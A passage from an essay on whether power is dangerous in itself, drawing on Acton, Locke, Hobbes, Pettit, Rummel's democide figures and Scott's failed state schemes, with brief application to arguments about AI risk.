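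*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) also compared animals with social groups, and reported no significant effect of danger on acceptance. But Mirabile and colleagues reanalysed the data, including some participants the original analysis had left out, and found an effect. None of these experiments asked about institutions, which are made up of people but are often described as machines. People will probably accept that ministries are dangerous on thin evidence if they think of a ministry as a tool, but they may want more evidence if they think of it as a group of officials. The results for tools are more relevant to AI, and they give us a reason to distrust how easily "AI is dangerous" sounds right.

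The sentence about institutions may also be a comparison. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes that how assertable "Gs are f" is depends on the probability that a G is f minus the probability that a relevant alternative to a G is f. If 20% of powerful institutions did great harm and 1% of weak ones did, the difference would be 19 percentage points and the sentence would be fairly assertable, even though most powerful institutions did no such harm. This claim is easier to defend than the majority reading, but it is partly true simply because weak institutions, such as village councils, lack the capacity to do harm on the scale of starving a million people.

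People can also confuse the probability that a powerful institution does great harm with the probability that a great harm came from a powerful institution. Stegenga (2024) argues in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* that generics can express several different conditional probabilities. Suppose a century had ten man-made catastrophes, each caused by a different one of 200 powerful institutions. Every catastrophe came from a powerful institution, but 95% of the powerful institutions caused none. A history of atrocities will always feature powerful actors, because only they can cause harm on that scale.

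### How reach alone can make catastrophe more likely

The arithmetic about the village council does give a real reason for concern, which a simple model can isolate. The model's numbers are illustrative and don't come from data about any actual institution or technology.

Suppose an actor's effect on society is *s* times *X*, where *s* is the actor's reach and *X* is how good or bad its effect is per unit of reach. *X* is unknown in advance and normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the actor does good on average but may do harm. A catastrophe is a loss greater than 10, which happens when *sX* is below −10, or when *X* is below −10/*s*. The probability of this is Φ(−10/*s* − 1), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*.

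| Reach (*s*) | Expected effect | Chance of a loss greater than 10 | Chance of a gain greater than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 13.6% | 81.6% |
| Without limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 15.9% | Approaches 84.1% |

When reach doubles from 5 to 10, the expected effect doubles and catastrophe becomes about 17 times as likely. So greater reach can make catastrophe more likely even as the expected effect improves, without anyone in the model becoming more malicious or careless. This happens because greater reach turns harms that would have been small into catastrophes. The chance that the actor does any harm is 15.9% at every level of reach, so the chance of catastrophe can't exceed that.

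The model supports the step in AI Impacts' argument that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. It doesn't support the majority reading, because the actor probably does good however powerful it is. As the actor's reach grows, large gains also become more likely, and they stay more likely than large losses at every level. At high levels of reach, the chance of catastrophe hardly changes, but the losses keep growing. In the worst 1% of outcomes, the loss is at least about 13 when *s* is 10 and at least about 133 when *s* is 100.

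Whether the actor has become more dangerous depends on how we measure risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, the standard technical meaning in many disciplines is an expected value, the badness of an unwanted event weighted by its probability. The expected loss from the model's bad outcomes is about 0.08*s*, so it grows with reach. The expected gain is about 1.08*s*, thirteen times as large at every level of reach. Someone who cares only about the net expected effect should therefore always want the actor to have more reach.

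The net figure alone can be a poor guide. Aven and colleagues warn that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for the risk to individuals, but not otherwise. An insurer with a million customers can expect a result close to the average. A society has one government at a time and may develop advanced AI only once, so it can't offset a catastrophe against the good results of many other attempts.

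The model assumes that reach leaves the mean and spread of *X* unchanged, and its results depend heavily on this. Suppose an actor's reach consists of 100 separate decisions with independent effects, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected total is still 100, but good and bad results now largely cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only 10 and the chance of a loss greater than 10 is practically zero. Reach is much more dangerous when a single error affects everyone, as when a hundred doctors follow the same faulty guideline instead of each using their own judgment and making different mistakes.

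Safeguards can also reduce the spread. If courts, inspectors or tests halved the standard deviation of *X*, an actor with a reach of 100 would have a 1.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, less than an actor with a tenth of its reach and no such safeguards. Experience can have a similar effect, because the spread partly represents what people don't know. AI Impacts records the objection that continued electricity production has enormous effects compared with stopping it, yet nobody considers electricity producers an existential risk for that reason. Electricity has great reach, but people have used it for well over a century and have a good idea of what it does. They have no comparable experience of advanced AI, so the spread could be much wider. This is a reason for concern about technologies that are both powerful and unfamiliar, rather than all powerful ones.

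The mean could change too. Many critics of power have thought that it makes its holder behave worse, a possibility the model leaves out. If a reach of 100 lowered the mean of *X* from 1 to 0 and left the spread unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would be 46% instead of 13.6%, and the expected benefit would be zero.

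## Why power has been held dangerous in itself

Critics such as the Victorian historian Lord Acton thought that power makes its holders behave worse, and Acton believed that more power makes them worse still. There are three other reasons for distrusting the powerful before they have done anything wrong. Nobody may be able to correct their mistakes, the people who seek power may be the least fit to have it, and it may be bad to live at someone's mercy even if that person never takes advantage of it.

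### Abuse

Acton's best-known sentence, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", comes from a quarrel about how to write history. He had reviewed two volumes on the papacy by the clergyman and historian Mandell Creighton. In a letter of April 1887, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, he complained that Creighton had called the later medieval popes tolerant and enlightened even though they had set up the Inquisition. Creighton thought historians should be slow to condemn people in authority. Acton answered that any presumption should go against holders of power, and should grow as their power grows.

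Acton's presumption against powerful people resembles the foragers' rule of avoiding small mushrooms, but he applied it mostly to the dead. He wanted historians to be severe because no court had been able to try these people. In his words, "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." Wrongly restraining a living official or a useful invention can do far more damage than misjudging a dead pope, so anyone who extends Acton's presumption to them has to show that it does more good than harm.

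Acton's way of judging also makes the powerful look worse than they are. He held that one great crime outweighs the rest of a career, so Calvin's part in the death of the heretic Servetus is enough to condemn him, however well he wrote. By that rule, a king who makes ten thousand important decisions will usually look worse than a shopkeeper of the same character who makes ten, because the king has far more chances to do something terrible. The historian Herbert Butterfield suspected a different bias. In a passage reproduced by Eliohs, an online library of historical writing, he found "too much zest" in Acton's talk of punishing wrongdoers and guessed that Acton had started with something he wanted to condemn.

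Acton was repeating an old idea. Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), wrote that everyone who has power is apt to abuse it and to carry it as far as it will go. He thought even virtue needs limits, so he wanted governments arranged so that "power should be a check to power". In a later passage he describes a slave-owner whose unlimited authority gradually makes him hasty, severe and cruel. Abuse could therefore arise because people already want more than their share and power lets them take it, or because power changes what they want. Choosing rulers carefully would help in the first case, but in the second even a well-chosen ruler would deteriorate.

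John Trenchard and Thomas Gordon, who published the essays known as *Cato's Letters* in London in the early 1720s, claimed that history has few examples of people trusted with great power who did not abuse it. They also thought the powerful try to remove whatever restrains them, including liberty. Gordon wrote that power "would do what it pleases, and have no check" (Online Library of Liberty, *Thomas Gordon on the nature of power to expand*). If he was right, a ruler's good behaviour under today's restraints is little evidence of how the ruler will behave later, because the ruler may be wearing the restraints down. Trenchard went further in *The encroaching Nature of Power, ever to be watched and checked* (1723), where he asserted that no magistrate had ever done as he pleased without ruining the people.

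David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* describes a case that refutes the claim that people always take all the power they can. The House of Commons controlled the money and could have used it to strip the crown of its powers one by one. Hume wrote that Cicero or Tacitus would have expected it to do so, but it never did. He explained this restraint by noting that the crown had many offices and honours to give out, and that most members stood to lose by a usurpation. His opponents called this patronage corruption, but he thought some of it necessary to preserve the constitution. The case is weaker evidence against the claim that people take power unless something specific stops them, because Hume identifies what stopped the Commons.

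Hume nevertheless accepted the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every person in it to be a knave, with no aim but private interest. He admitted that this is "false in fact" but gave two reasons why it is still a sound rule. People are less honest in public life than in private, because members of a party can rely on its approval and soon stop caring what their opponents say. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, it acts as if none of them cared about the public. Someone designing a government can therefore plan for dishonest politicians without believing that every politician is dishonest.

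But treating people as knaves may make them behave like knaves. The economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that laws built on distrust can weaken people's willingness to act well for its own sake. An official who has to justify every taxi fare may start asking what the rules let him claim instead of what would serve the public. This is a reason to choose checks carefully. It counts most against petty checks and much less against elections and independent courts, which still let an honest minister take pride in her honesty.

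### An experiment on whether power corrupts

We can't tell whether power corrupts people just by watching officials, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek office. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning power at random. For their first experiment, they recruited 478 people from business classes at a Swiss university and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with their followers, who were in the same room but didn't know which leader was theirs.

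By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's share by 20, or take 50 more and reduce the follower's share by 60. Some leaders had three followers. Some also had a fourth option, to take 150 more and reduce the followers' combined share by 180. Taking extra money therefore always left the group poorer. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader would do so.

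| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The number of followers is a small-scale version of reach, and increasing it made leaders more selfish even though they gained nothing extra. But it also spread the harm across more people. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were hurting each person less. They compare this to stealing from taxpayers, where each citizen loses very little but the total can be huge. The effect of the fourth option is easier to explain, because it offered three times the gain, so leaders may have faced a bigger temptation without becoming worse people.

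The second experiment, with 168 leaders, began by asking participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed taking the extra money, and the researchers told everyone the result. The leaders, who all started with one follower, then made fifteen decisions in three stages. The researchers gave 72 of them two more followers in the second stage and the very lucrative option in the third, and changed nothing for the other 96.

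Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. For those who gained power, the estimated chance of taking it in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at first, 25% after they got extra followers and 39% after they also got an extra option. For those whose power stayed the same, it remained around 14%. The rise from 20% to 25%, the only one due to extra followers alone, fell just short of statistical significance.

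Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty took less money at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a later experiment with 206 people, in which researchers examined whether self-regard explained the effect and again considered testosterone.

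These results support Acton up to a point. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that he was "partially right", because corruption also depends on the person. We can't tell from the results how a minister behaves after ten years in office. Acton's sentence also leaves out one finding, that even a little power was enough for most people to misbehave when there was no check on it. More than half of the leaders whose power never grew broke the rule they had endorsed. They had only one follower each, but that follower couldn't object and nobody could punish the leader.

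### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In the *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke argued that absolute monarchy is dangerous even if kings are no worse than their subjects. He remarked that a man who would have been insolent in the woods of America would probably be little better on a throne. He thought it much worse to be exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Nobody can be sure that the commander's will is better than other people's, and his force is 100,000 times as strong.

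Suppose each of the 100,000 has a 1% chance of turning on his neighbours in a given year. If they act separately, about a thousand will attack, and the other 99,000 can help to stop them. If they all obey a commander who has the same 1% chance of ordering an attack, the expected number of attackers is still a thousand. But on average, nobody attacks in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all of them attack, leaving nobody to help stop them. The commander is no worse than the average man, so the added danger comes from making everyone's actions depend on his decision.

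The subject of an absolute king can take a dispute with a neighbour to a judge, but he also has nobody to appeal to in a dispute with the king, who is himself the judge. Locke thought this left him worse off than having no government, because without one he could at least defend himself. He compared people who accept such a ruler out of fear of one another to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe "to be devoured by Lions". He allowed that some early rulers may have been excellent men whom others trusted without conditions, but he thought trouble came when their successors inherited the power without the character. So even if people are right about the present ruler, his power may still be dangerous because it can outlast him.

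In *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to adopt the United States Constitution, Madison argued that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. He considered elections the main safeguard but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". Each branch should be independent, and its officials should have personal reasons to resist the others. The legislature, as the strongest branch, should have two chambers. The states and the federal government should check each other. Madison also thought a large country would contain so many different interests that an unjust majority would seldom form.

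Madison also wrote that no controls on government would be necessary if angels governed. That is true only if angels never make mistakes. A kind and public-spirited ruler who wrongly believes that draining a marsh will produce good farmland can ruin a province, and he may drain the next marsh too if his officials are afraid to tell him that the harvest failed. The philosopher Karl Popper took account of this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He asked how people could organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers couldn't do too much damage, rather than asking who should rule.

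Dividing power can also protect mistakes. If two chambers and a president must agree to pass a law, they must usually agree to repeal it too, so a bad law may survive because one chamber likes it. A central bank, by contrast, can reverse a mistaken interest rate decision at its next meeting without asking anyone. The important thing is that somebody notices the mistake and can get it corrected, and separate branches are only one way to achieve that.

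The argument from uncorrected mistakes is mainly about whether anyone can overrule the powerful, not how many people they affect. A prime minister affects millions but can lose a court case or a vote, while a ship's captain in the middle of the ocean has only thirty people under him and nobody who can overrule him. Reach still matters because it makes mistakes bigger and can help the powerful avoid correction. Locke observed that a king can use his sword to silence those who question him. A captain can do the same only until the ship reaches port.

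### Hobbes on the danger of too little power

Thomas Hobbes, writing just after the English Civil War, thought people should fear the absence of a strong ruler more than the ruler. In *Leviathan* (1651) he starts from the observation that people are roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of others. Without a common power over them, they fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. The fight for safety doesn't require anyone to be wicked. If I can't trust my neighbour not to attack me, I have a reason to attack first, and he can reason the same way about me.

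Hobbes's solution was a sovereign strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping the peace. He admitted that people could imagine many evils coming from such unlimited power, but he thought perpetual war of everyone against his neighbour was much worse. He also argued that a king has reason to treat his subjects tolerably, because he can't be rich or secure if they are poor and weak. In the example of the commander and his 100,000 men, Hobbes would point to the ninety-nine years of peace.

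Hobbes's argument against limiting the sovereign is more ingenious. If the law binds the sovereign, somebody must judge whether he has broken it and punish him if so. That judge is then the real sovereign and needs another judge to watch him, and so on without end. Madison's design avoids this regress by having the branches of government check one another in a circle, so that no branch is at the top. Britain already had something like this when Hume wrote, and neither Britain nor the United States has lived in permanent civil war since, so Hobbes was wrong that people must choose between an unlimited ruler and no effective government.

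Hobbes was right, however, about something that Locke's joke about polecats obscures: private individuals can also kill people, if there are enough of them. Madison agreed that government must first be able to control the governed, and he compared a society in which the stronger faction can oppress the weaker to anarchy. Whether strong states have caused more deaths than they have prevented is a historical question. But Hobbes's reasoning creates a difficulty for the burden premise, since a precaution that weakens a power also weakens its protection against other dangers. Someone who wants to restrain a police force before it has done anything wrong, for example, needs some idea of how the restraints will affect burglary.

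### Who seeks power

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that good people don't want to rule, and agree to mainly for fear of being ruled by someone worse. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a more detailed version in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that a regime that plans the whole of society will sometimes have to do things that decent people find repugnant. Decent people will avoid the jobs that involve such acts, while unscrupulous people will take them and be promoted. The system therefore selects people who were already bad, so nobody has to become worse in office.

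Acton's letter also contains this idea, though it is better known for saying that power corrupts. He says that great men are "almost always bad men" even if they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse. But his examples of wicked rulers don't fit the idea that power attracts bad people. They include Henry VIII, Philip II, Elizabeth I, Louis XIV and Mary Stuart, who all inherited their thrones, Mary as an infant. If that attraction were the main cause of tyranny, hereditary monarchs should have been noticeably gentler than rulers who fought their way to the top, and Acton saw no such difference.

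People also seek power for good reasons. Someone who wants clean water in every village may stand for parliament because a parliament can pay for it. Which motive is more common seems to depend on the job. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017) that Indian university students who cheated in a dice game were more likely than others to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite among Danish students in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019). The obvious explanation is that public office offers more to a dishonest person in a country where officials often take bribes. If so, dishonest people are drawn to the chance to abuse power without being caught, and a country can reduce that chance without making its government less powerful.

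### Domination without harm

Hobbes made fun of the Italian city of Lucca for writing "Libertas" on its towers. He said a citizen of Lucca was no more exempt from serving the state than a subject of the sultan in Constantinople. James Harrington replied in *Oceana* (1656) that even the greatest official in Constantinople kept his property and his head only at the sultan's pleasure. Even if the sultan never took either, Harrington argued, the official was less free than a citizen of Lucca, whose life and property depended on the law.

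The philosopher Philip Pettit developed this into a general theory in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never gives him an order. Pettit says this slave isn't free, because he does as he likes only by his master's permission. A theory that defines freedom as the absence of interference would count him as free. Pettit also holds that a fair tax interferes with people but doesn't dominate them, provided that they share control over the government that imposes it.

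When John Stuart Mill married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he deplored the legal power that marriage gave him over her and promised in writing never to use it. But the promise had no legal force, so she depended on his willingness to keep it. On Pettit's view, the law had wronged her even though her husband behaved perfectly.

The objection to domination differs from other reasons for distrusting power because it doesn't depend on predicting abuse. Someone can accept evidence that a king won't abuse his position and still object to his having unchecked power. But "dangerous" isn't quite the right word for what is wrong, since a slave with a kind master is in a bad position today, however likely he is to suffer later. The theory therefore supports the view that unchecked power is objectionable by default, but a conclusion about risk requires a further step.

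Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who understand freedom as the absence of interference, argue that only the probability of interference matters, so people are less free the more likely others are to prevent them from doing things. On this view, a slave whose master would almost certainly never interfere is nearly as free as anyone else. Most slaves are very unfree because their masters usually do interfere, or would if the slaves stopped flattering them. Pettit objects that people could then become freer by ingratiating themselves. If a prisoner flatters his guard until the guard leaves the door open, interference becomes less likely, but it seems wrong to say that flattery has made the prisoner free when he still depends on the guard's mood. However, I find it hard to see the prisoner's success as worthless, and a defender of Carter and Kramer can say that he has gained some freedom by giving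 up his dignity.

Thomas Simpson raises a different objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He points out that enough people acting together could interfere with anyone. Ten of your neighbours could break down your door tonight. The police could stop them, but the police could also break down your door, and so could a large enough crowd of citizens, even if the police were on your side. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated and no constitution can change that, which would make the theory useless.

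Republicans reply that a possible coalition is not yet an agent, and Pettit holds that only an agent, whether a person or an organised group, can dominate. Your ten neighbours have no common plan and no way of deciding on one, so at present there is no group with the capacity to break in. If they formed one, the threat of domination would come from that new group. Laws and shared expectations also make it hard for them to combine, since each has reason to think the others would refuse and call the police.

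If, as this reply implies, the difficulty of organising ten neighbours protects you from domination, it is unclear why a slave isn't also protected by how hard a kind master would find it to be cruel. Republicans can say that the difficulty of organising is outside the neighbours' control, while the master is held back only by his own character. But organising can be more or less difficult, and a few telephone calls might be enough. To decide whether a loose group dominates anyone, we would then have to estimate how easily it could organise, which requires some of the forecasting that the theory was supposed to avoid.

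The question of whether a group could organise itself is a less serious problem for Pettit's theory when applied to states, monopolies and media companies, because they have chains of command, budgets and premises. The hard cases are crowds, majorities and markets. His theory is therefore most convincing about the institutions that the general premise uses as examples, though it applies just as well to a husband's power over his wife. Domination doesn't depend on reach, although greater reach increases the number of people who are dominated and makes it harder for them to leave.

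### Which reasons need a human holder

The argument from abuse and the argument that bad people seek power both depend on the human motives of ambition, vanity and pleasure in getting away with something. Neither argument applies to a holder of power that lacks these motives, unless someone shows that it has others just as bad. Part of Hume's maxim would still apply, because he meant it for designers who can't tell in advance which people are knaves, and designers could have the same difficulty with any holder of power. The argument about who seeks power also applies in a different form to anything that people own. For example, people who want to control public opinion may compete to buy a printing press.

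The argument from uncorrected mistakes applies to any holder of power that can be wrong and that others can't overrule. That includes a well-meaning committee as much as a tyrant, and it would include a machine. The argument even partly applies when nobody is in charge, as with the changes that electricity made to daily life. Madison's remedy applies less widely, since his branches of government check each other only because their officials want to keep their own powers.

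Domination requires an agent that could interfere with others at will, but the agent need not be malicious or even human. A company can dominate its workers even if no director could do so alone, and an AI system might dominate people if it could choose to interfere with them and they couldn't stop it.

So the two reasons that don't rely on human motives apply beyond kings and ministers, but neither shows that reach alone makes power dangerous. They count against power that the people subject to it can't correct or control. Denmark's government would pass that test despite its reach. A defender of the general premise can adopt this narrower version, but must then show both that a new power can change people's lives and that they lack effective control over it.

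## What the record of states, monopolies and media shows

The historical record can help decide whether power is dangerous by default or, more narrowly, when people can't correct it. If reach makes power dangerous, institutions that affect more people, or more of their lives, should do more harm even when equally decent people run them under equally strong checks. If who runs an institution and how it is checked matter more, the harm should change when it changes hands or escapes supervision, even if its reach stays the same.

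### Killings by governments

In *Death By Government*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel rewrote Acton's sentence as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely" and tried to prove it by counting deaths. From over a thousand sources, he collected more than 8,100 estimates of democide, his word for the killing of unarmed people by governments, and calculated low, middle and high figures for 219 regimes and other groups. The middle figures total almost 170 million deaths between 1900 and 1987, compared with about 38.5 million deaths in battle. By his count, totalitarian governments killed about 138 million people and democracies killed about 1% of the total. Other regimes and groups, mostly ordinary dictatorships, killed the remaining roughly 30 million.

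Rummel explains the difference by what he calls cross-pressures. In a country with independent churches, unions, parties and newspapers, officials belong to several groups that want different things. This makes it hard for enough of them to agree on mass murder, and somebody would probably tell a journalist. He thinks unchecked power leads to killing only when rulers also have a motive, such as hatred of a minority, and an occasion, usually a war or a revolution.

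Many specialists think Rummel's death totals are much too high. He used the middle of the range of published guesses, which is no more reliable than the guesses themselves, and many of those about closed countries came from exiles and propagandists. Rummel put deaths in the Soviet labour camps at almost 40 million over some seventy years. Historians who later gained access to the Soviet archives found records of roughly 1.6 million camp deaths between 1930 and 1953. The records are incomplete, partly because camps released some prisoners who were about to die, but few historians think they omit tens of millions of deaths. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's estimate for communist Yugoslavia and judged it greatly exaggerated. Rummel replied that an error about one country could not refute a pattern across many.

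Definitions affect death counts as much as sources do. Rummel notes that Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr counted no more than 16 million victims of genocide and political mass murder between the Second World War and the late 1980s. That is less than half of the 35 million deaths he attributes to the Chinese Communist Party alone. He later raised his total for the century to 262 million, mainly because he decided to count the famine under Mao as deliberate and include more deaths under colonial rule.

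The contrast between dictatorships and democracies is more reliable than the totals. If the totalitarian figure were four times too high, the true number would be about 35 million, still many times the figure for democracies but only slightly more than the figure for other dictatorships. The claim that totalitarian governments are much worse than other dictatorships therefore depends more on the disputed numbers.

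Rummel's treatment of killing by democracies is less convincing. Nearly all of it happened abroad, and his examples include the British food blockade of Germany, American massacres in the Philippines and the bombing of German and Japanese cities. He argues that officials hid these acts from voters and reporters, so the cases confirm his principle. But if every killing by a democracy shows that some part of its government was unchecked, no killing could count against him. Some of the best-known cases also weren't secret. The American government announced the bombing of Hiroshima within a day, and most Americans approved. A better explanation is that elections protect the people who can vote in them, and these victims couldn't. British voters had little reason to punish a minister for hunger in Germany.

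Rummel also uses "power" to mean the ability to act arbitrarily, which is close to Mann's despotic power, and he ranks governments by how few checks they face rather than by their reach. But his figures suggest that greater reach makes an unchecked government deadlier. The Khmer Rouge killed over 31% of Cambodians in less than four years, a far higher rate than under Stalin or Mao, but the Soviet and Chinese governments killed many more people because they ruled many more. Totalitarian governments also reach further into daily life than ordinary dictatorships do, and a ruler with informers in every village can find more victims.

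In Rummel's count of government killing, the highest published, fifteen regimes killed about 151 million people, almost nine-tenths of the total. Most governments did nothing comparable. His figures contradict the general premise if it means that most powerful institutions do great harm.

### Violence with and without states

Rummel counted the people governments killed but not those they kept alive. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before national governments and the World Health Organization eradicated it in the late 1970s. Vaccinators had to trace infected people in remote villages, which took much the same administrative reach as running a secret police force.

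Hobbes thought that governments also save lives by stopping their subjects from killing one another. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended a version of this claim in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He collected data from 21 archaeological sites and found that violence caused about 15% of deaths on average. For the twentieth century, including its wars, genocides and man-made famines, he put the share at about 3%. If both figures are right, someone born into a stateless society was about five times as likely to die violently as someone born in the twentieth century.

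The first figure is the weak one. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, in *Pinker's List* (2013), argued that some of the sites were duplicates, that others contained only one violent death, and that most of the rest were listed because their remains were unusually bloody. Archaeologists write more about mass graves than about cemeteries where people died of fever. The problem with evidence from living peoples is that most anthropologists arrived after traders and colonists had brought guns, disease and land disputes. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers and found that over half involved one killer and one victim, usually in a personal quarrel. That counts against the idea that foragers were constantly at war, but it doesn't show that they were safe, since quarrels alone can cause a high death rate.

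Records from Europe are better. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that homicide in several parts of Europe fell from between 20 and 40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to around 1 in the twentieth century. During the same centuries, states built up courts and police and stopped noblemen from keeping private armies. Manners, literacy and medicine also changed, so we can't credit the state with the whole decline. But homicide fell sharply as what Mann calls the infrastructural power of states grew enormously.

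These findings are compatible with Rummel's. A state can reduce everyday killing while making it possible for one decision to kill millions, as with Locke's commander and his 100,000 men. Someone who worries most about the worst outcomes could still prefer many small dangers to one large one. But whether states make violent death more likely depends on both kinds of killing, and the European evidence suggests that states with strong checks reduce everyday violence without regularly attacking their own people.

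### Scott's four conditions

Governments have also done enormous damage while trying to help. The political scientist James C. Scott studied such schemes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), including Soviet collective farms and the resettlement of Tanzanian villagers. He concluded that the worst disasters required four conditions together:

1. The state has made society legible, using such tools as maps, censuses, surnames and land registers, so that officials can see whom and what they govern.
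2. Its planners hold what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, a confidence that experts can redesign society scientifically and need not learn from the people who live in it.
3. An authoritarian government is willing and able to use force to carry out the plan.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or colonial rule.

Of Scott's four conditions, legibility is the one closest to reach, and he thought it as necessary for welfare as for tyranny. During the German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map with one dot for every ten Jews. Officials could in principle have used such a map to bring people food. Denmark has given every resident a registration number since 1968, and its government knows far more about its people than Stalin's officials knew about the peasants, but Denmark lacks the other three conditions.

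The Tanzanian case shows how the third condition can vary. Between 1973 and 1976, President Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, many of them beside roads and far from the fields people knew. Harvests suffered and the country had to import food. But the scheme killed far fewer people than Soviet collectivisation. Scott attributes this partly to Tanzania's weaker, less ruthless government and partly to villagers who slipped away.

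Scott picked his cases because they had failed. He can still use them to test his claim that the four conditions are necessary for disaster, by checking whether all four were present each time. If he claimed that the conditions usually lead to disaster, choosing only failures would be a serious problem, because he would also need to look for places where all four were present and nothing terrible happened.

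India's sterilisation campaign in the 1970s fits Scott's argument. In June 1975, Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, censored the press and jailed its opponents. Officials with sterilisation quotas then pressured poor men into having vasectomies, sometimes by withholding wages or land. The number of sterilisations rose from about 2.7 million in 1975–76 to over 8 million in 1976–77. Voters removed Gandhi from office in March 1977, and the number fell to under a million the following year. The clinics, officials and population registers were much the same throughout, so a change in the state's reach can't explain either the rise or the fall.

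### A company that governed Bengal

The East India Company probably did the worst harm of any monopoly. England's government gave it the sole right to English trade with Asia in 1600. For a century and a half it was a rich and often corrupt trading firm that needed Indian rulers' permission to do business. Its army then defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where more than 20 million people lived.

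A drought in 1769 led to famine in 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, estimated that a third of the inhabitants had died, which would be up to 10 million people. The historian Rajat Datta argues for a much lower figure, a little over a million. The Company made the famine worse. Hastings reported to London that it had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, even though many taxpayers had died. Critics at the time also accused Company employees of trading in grain while people starved.

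In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith attributed this behaviour to the position of the Company's men. An ordinary king has some reason to want a prosperous country, because he and his heirs will live off it. The Company's employees wanted to make a fortune and sail home, and once they had left with their money, they would have lost nothing if an earthquake had swallowed Bengal. According to Smith, many shareholders bought their stock for a say in appointing these men, and cared little about the dividend and even less about whether India prospered. His explanation relies on what these people wanted and who could punish them, and the size of the territory matters only because it determined how many people suffered.

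The case is extreme partly because the Company was no longer just a monopoly. It also had soldiers and tax collectors, which monopolists usually lack. In 1765 it gained reach and lost its main check, since the Indian rulers who could once have expelled its traders now depended on its army. Because both changes happened at once, we can't tell from the famine which did more harm.

Later Indian history makes it a little easier to separate the effects of power from those of weak accountability. Parliament tightened its supervision of the East India Company from 1773 and the Crown took over in 1858, but severe famines continued, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed two to three million people. Parliament was a real check, but the people who starved couldn't vote for it. Since independence in 1947, India has had no famine on that scale, although its government reaches much further into village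 life. The economist Amartya Sen credits elections and a free press, which put pressure on the government to send food. But better roads and harvests also helped, and Bangladesh had a serious famine in 1974 under an elected government. Sen and Jean Drèze also pointed out that India's democracy was much worse at preventing ordinary malnutrition, which kills people steadily and gets less news coverage.

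### Monopoly and prices

Most companies with market power charge more than they would if their customers had better alternatives, but they don't starve anyone. Economists measure this with the markup, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit (its marginal cost).

Companies rarely report marginal cost, so economists infer it. Suppose a firm uses 1% more of some input, such as materials, and this raises its output by *θ*%. The extra input costs 1% of what the firm already spends on it, so marginal cost is roughly that spending divided by *θ* times output. Dividing the price by this figure gives

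markup = *θ* × (sales ÷ spending on the input).

If *θ* is 0.85 and a firm spends 70 cents on the input for every dollar of sales, its markup is 1.21, which means its price is 21% above marginal cost. If it spends 53 cents, the markup is about 1.60.

Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger applied this method to American listed companies in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020). They estimated that the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% by 2016, while the average profit rate rose from 1% to 8%. The typical firm's markup hardly changed. The increase came from firms with already high markups, which raised their markups further and took a larger share of sales.

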